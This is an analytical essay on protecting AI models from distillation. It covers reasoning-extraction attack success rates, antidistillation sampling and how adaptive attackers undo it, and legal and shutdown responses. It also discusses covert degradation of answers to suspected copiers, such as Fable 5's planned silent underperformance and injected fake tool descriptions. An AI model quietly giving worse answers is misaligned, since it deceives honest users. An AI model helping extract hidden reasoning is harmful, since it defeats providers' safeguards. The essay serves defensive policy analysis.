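The 90 to 99% figure measures how much reasoning was collected, not how much ability was transferred. 许 reports an Anthropic experiment in which a student model scored 80.4% on a programming test after training on full reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8, and 71.8% after training on summaries. Someone restricted to summaries could still train a good programming model, although we can't tell how much of the student's ability came from Claude without its starting score. The 90 to 99% figure also comes from Anthropic's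 own platform, and Anthropic warns that copiers can move to a less protected model. The figure has little bearing on an intruder who wants an exploit, because the exploit appears in the ordinary answer.

### OpenAI's extraction tests

OpenAI published more detail about its measurements in November. Six attacker models tried to extract hidden reasoning, adapting their approach to the target's responses. They had only the information an outside user would see. The table gives their average success rates and roughly how many attempts would produce 1,000 traces if each success produced one.

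| Target of the attack | GPT-6 Astra at launch | GPT-6.2 Astra | Attempts for 1,000 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning behind an earlier answer | 54.0% | 0.2% | 1,900, rising to 500,000 |
| Reasoning behind the current answer | 22.9% | 0.9% | 4,400, rising to 110,000 |

The improvement is large enough to change what an intruder could do with brief access. Fifty programs could still send 500,000 requests in three and a half days, but a restricted model's provider ought to notice that many attempts from one account. The estimate could still be too optimistic because averages don't show which successful attempts can be reused, like those in the campaign to extract Claude's reasoning.

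The two columns also differ in the model and its safeguards, so we can't tell from the results how much each contributed. OpenAI had trained the newer model to refuse extraction attempts and added classifiers that check its answers and the data it sends to outside tools. It also tied hidden reasoning to the conversation that produced it. OpenAI ran the tests itself, and attackers more inventive than its six models might do better. OpenAI has started applying some of these protections to the older GPT-6 Astra.

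Classifiers check individual requests, so OpenAI also searches for groups of accounts that act together. It says it takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, many more than before the summer. OpenAI mainly targets networks of fake accounts and could easily miss one stolen login among them.

These protections also burden honest developers. Many shorten long conversations by replacing old messages with summaries, or trim the output of tools to save money. With the new OpenAI models, these changes make the system discard the reasoning that followed. The model then has to redo that reasoning, which costs more, takes longer and can produce a worse answer. Anthropic also warns that dropping reasoning blocks can greatly increase the number of tokens a job uses. Both companies offer tools for shortening conversations safely, but developers have to rewrite software to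 use them.

OpenAI has not published the rate at which its defences block honest requests, so nobody outside the company can compare its trade-off with Anthropic's. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee in April that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use. A laboratory can reasonably accept more inconvenience for a restricted model with a few dozen carefully chosen customers than for a public one.

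### How antidistillation sampling works

Another kind of defence leaves the answers visible but makes them worse for training. Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this by changing how the teacher model chooses each token.

The defence multiplies the probability of each possible next token by e^(λΔ), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Δ is an estimate of how much training on that token would harm a student model, and λ sets the strength of the defence, with λ = 0 leaving the probabilities unchanged.

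The provider estimates Δ with a proxy, a small model that stands in for the student. The provider shifts the proxy's weights slightly in the direction that makes it worse at a chosen task, such as mathematics. A token gets a high Δ if the worsened proxy gives it a higher probability than the original proxy did, because learning to write that token would shift a student's weights in the same direction.

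Suppose the teacher gives one token a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, with Δ values of 0 and 10. If λ is 0.1, the second token's weight becomes 0.4 × e ≈ 1.09. After rescaling, the probabilities are about 0.36 and 0.64, so the teacher now usually picks the token that is worse for a student. That token was also the less suitable one by the teacher's original probabilities, so the defence harms honest users too. In the range of settings Libon and colleagues studied, the student's accuracy fell by roughly 40% while the teacher's fell by 20%.

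### Why the assumed attacker matters so much

Those figures apply to a passive attacker who sends each question once and trains on whatever comes back. Libon and colleagues repeated the experiment with more realistic attackers, using 5,231 school mathematics problems, a teacher model with 7 billion parameters and a student model with 3 billion.

Under the original assumptions, the defence's stronger settings left the student less accurate than if it had never trained on the teacher's answers. But simple clean-up of the collected text brought the student above its starting accuracy at every setting tested, without extra queries or any knowledge of the defence.

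With twice as many calls as problems, the student recovered almost all the lost accuracy at the three weakest of the five settings. The researchers argue that this is a fair number of calls to assume, because honest users also ask again when they get a bad answer. If the defence reduces the teacher's accuracy to 70%, an honest user needs at least 1/0.7 ≈ 1.4 attempts per problem on average, or about 7,500 calls for the whole set. A stronger defence forces honest users to make more calls, so an attacker who behaves like them can make more calls too.

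The interface mattered too. When users could supply the first word of the teacher's reply, the student gained about 5 percentage points more. With larger query budgets, it then recovered nearly all its lost accuracy at every setting. The same defence could therefore look strong or almost useless depending on the query budget (*Q*) and interface profile (*P*). Libon and colleagues worry that a provider who doesn't specify them will think it is protected when it isn't.

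*The Distillation Game* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about other defences. Students that adapted to the leading defences were roughly 50% more accurate than passive students, so if a passive student scored 40%, one that adapted would score about 60%. These defences also slow the teacher. On one mathematics test, the best of them took about 2.9 times the usual generation time, compared with 1.6 times for a method that gave nearly as much protection once students adapted.

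Brief access helps this kind of defence in one way, because an outsider who has time to send each prompt only once can't ask again for better answers. But they can still clean up the text they collected after they lose access.

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids harming honest users by changing only the random draws behind the answers. Each account still receives ordinary, independent answers, but the system reuses the same random draws when different accounts ask similar questions, so those accounts tend to receive similar answers. In the simplest version, 50 accounts that each collect 200 answers all get the same 200, so their combined data is about as useful for training as one account's.

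In the team's experiments on mathematics and programming, student models trained on such data did worse. The method could help against a reseller's pool of thousands of accounts, at least when many of the accounts are used to ask about the same subject. It does not protect against an intruder with one stolen login, because the intruder gets exactly what an honest user would.

### Should suspected copiers get worse answers?

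The US agencies recommend going further and "subtly" altering responses to suspected copiers. A visible refusal reveals which accounts the provider has identified, so copiers switch to others. If the answers quietly get worse instead, copiers may keep paying for bad data and damage their own models with it.

Providers have already tried milder forms of this. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which revealed that the API sometimes added descriptions of fake tools to the model's instructions. A model trained on the resulting transcripts would learn about tools that don't exist.

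Anthropic went further with Fable 5 in June. It planned to make the model less effective at helping to develop leading language models, without telling the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to this plan, which was described in the model's system card. Anthropic estimated that the change would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It withdrew the policy after researchers objected strongly.

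*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that no clear line separates developing a leading model from other AI research, including much safety research, and that Anthropic's classifiers had often flagged harmless requests. Anthropic could also have made these safeguards visible, since Fable 5 already told users when its other safeguards had passed a request to an older model.

False positives do more harm when the user can't see them. Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from a copier, and a classifier catches every such request but also flags 0.1% of honest ones. In a million requests, the provider would alter its answers to 100 from copiers and about 1,000 from honest users. An honest user who gets a refusal can complain or use another model. One who gets a subtly worse program may use it, and a security engineer might install a bad fix and believe the problem is solved. Once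 customers know that a provider alters answers, they have reason to doubt even the unaltered ones.

The alterations may not even fool the copiers. The agencies report that Chinese developers have "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" for detecting such countermeasures. Secret alteration is a poor default because a large copying operation can test the answers it collects, while an ordinary customer usually trusts them. It is easiest to justify for accounts that investigators have already tied to a fraudulent network, but the provider could close those accounts instead. The remaining use is in a short investigation, when staff want to keep watching an account without helping the copier. Even then, switching the account to an older public model would be safer than inventing errors, because any honest user caught by mistake would still get a normal answer.

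### What the law can do

A laboratory might also sue, or ask prosecutors to act. Sokhansanj doubts that most distillation counts as theft. Copyright doesn't help much, because distillation doesn't copy the model's code, and AI-written text without enough human authorship has no copyright. Patents don't suit these cases well either, and the leading laboratories haven't claimed that copiers infringe any patents.

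Trade-secret law protects information that its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret. A public model's ordinary answers are unlikely to qualify, because anyone with an account can see them. The best counterargument is that someone with a network of fake accounts can learn more than any normal customer could. An American appeals court let a somewhat similar claim proceed in *Compulife Software v. Newman*, where the defendant had allegedly collected insurance quotes on a huge scale. But that case involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied code.

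Sokhansanj accepted that full hidden reasoning would be different, but wrote in July that there was no evidence of copiers obtaining it. That claim is harder to maintain after OpenAI's September account of the campaign against its models, though OpenAI hasn't said how much reasoning the operators extracted. His argument also applies less well to a restricted model than to a public one, because only vetted users can get its ordinary answers. A laboratory that binds those users to secrecy would probably have a better claim, but no court appears to have ruled on this.

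The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, looks more promising. Breaking a website's terms of service doesn't usually violate the Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court focused on whether someone entered a part of a system closed to them, not on why they wanted the information. Someone who pays for a public model and trains on its answers may therefore escape liability. Someone who uses another person's login, or returns under a false name after the provider has cut them off, is in a weaker position. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered others' details on a public state website to get protected records.

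By that reasoning, someone who breaks into a restricted model could be easier to prosecute than a company that distils a public one. The contractor in the April group is a less clear case, because they had permission to use some Anthropic models. A laboratory can help its case by clearly marking restricted models as closed, checking permissions on every request and recording when it revokes someone's access.

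Governments can also impose sanctions. Just Security has published a proposal to use existing US powers in stages against Chinese copiers, and a House committee approved a bill in April that includes sanctions. Sokhansanj thinks sanctions may work better as punishment than as a way to stop distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, pointed to technical solutions in July, even though his company had been asking the government to act (Semafor, *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*, 2026). The technical results since then mostly support him. Legal action may deter a company with assets and customers in the United States, but anyone who has learned an exploit will still know it.

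### When to shut the model down

A full shutdown stops everyone from using the model, including defenders and paying customers who had nothing to do with the incident. It can't retrieve anything that outsiders have already taken. Its benefit is therefore limited to preventing future harm that a narrower response would not prevent.

If the laboratory knows which login the intruder used, cancelling it prevents nearly as much harm as shutting down the model and disrupts almost no one else. If the problem is a jailbreak for one kind of task, the laboratory can send requests for that task to an older model while it repairs the safeguards. The June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 probably did more harm than it prevented, since the bypass gave almost no uplift, judging by the evidence in Amazon's report.

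A shutdown makes more sense when intruders are still active, their route is unknown, and the model can do serious damage that public models can't. It is also much less disruptive for a restricted model. Suspending a few dozen vetted organisations for a day while they replace their logins is a nuisance, whereas Fable 5's 18-day absence affected hundreds of millions of people by Anthropic's estimate. There seems to be no published estimate of what that absence cost customers, or of how many flaws went unfixed because defenders had lost access to Mythos 5.

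Anthropic has shown that a partial pause is workable in its own research. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company paused only the higher-risk training exercises for unreleased models while it built better monitoring. Most resumed after several weeks, and some stayed paused until staff could review them individually. Those exercises didn't involve outside intruders, but a laboratory could restore access to a restricted model in the same way, starting with the partners whose logins and records it has already checked.
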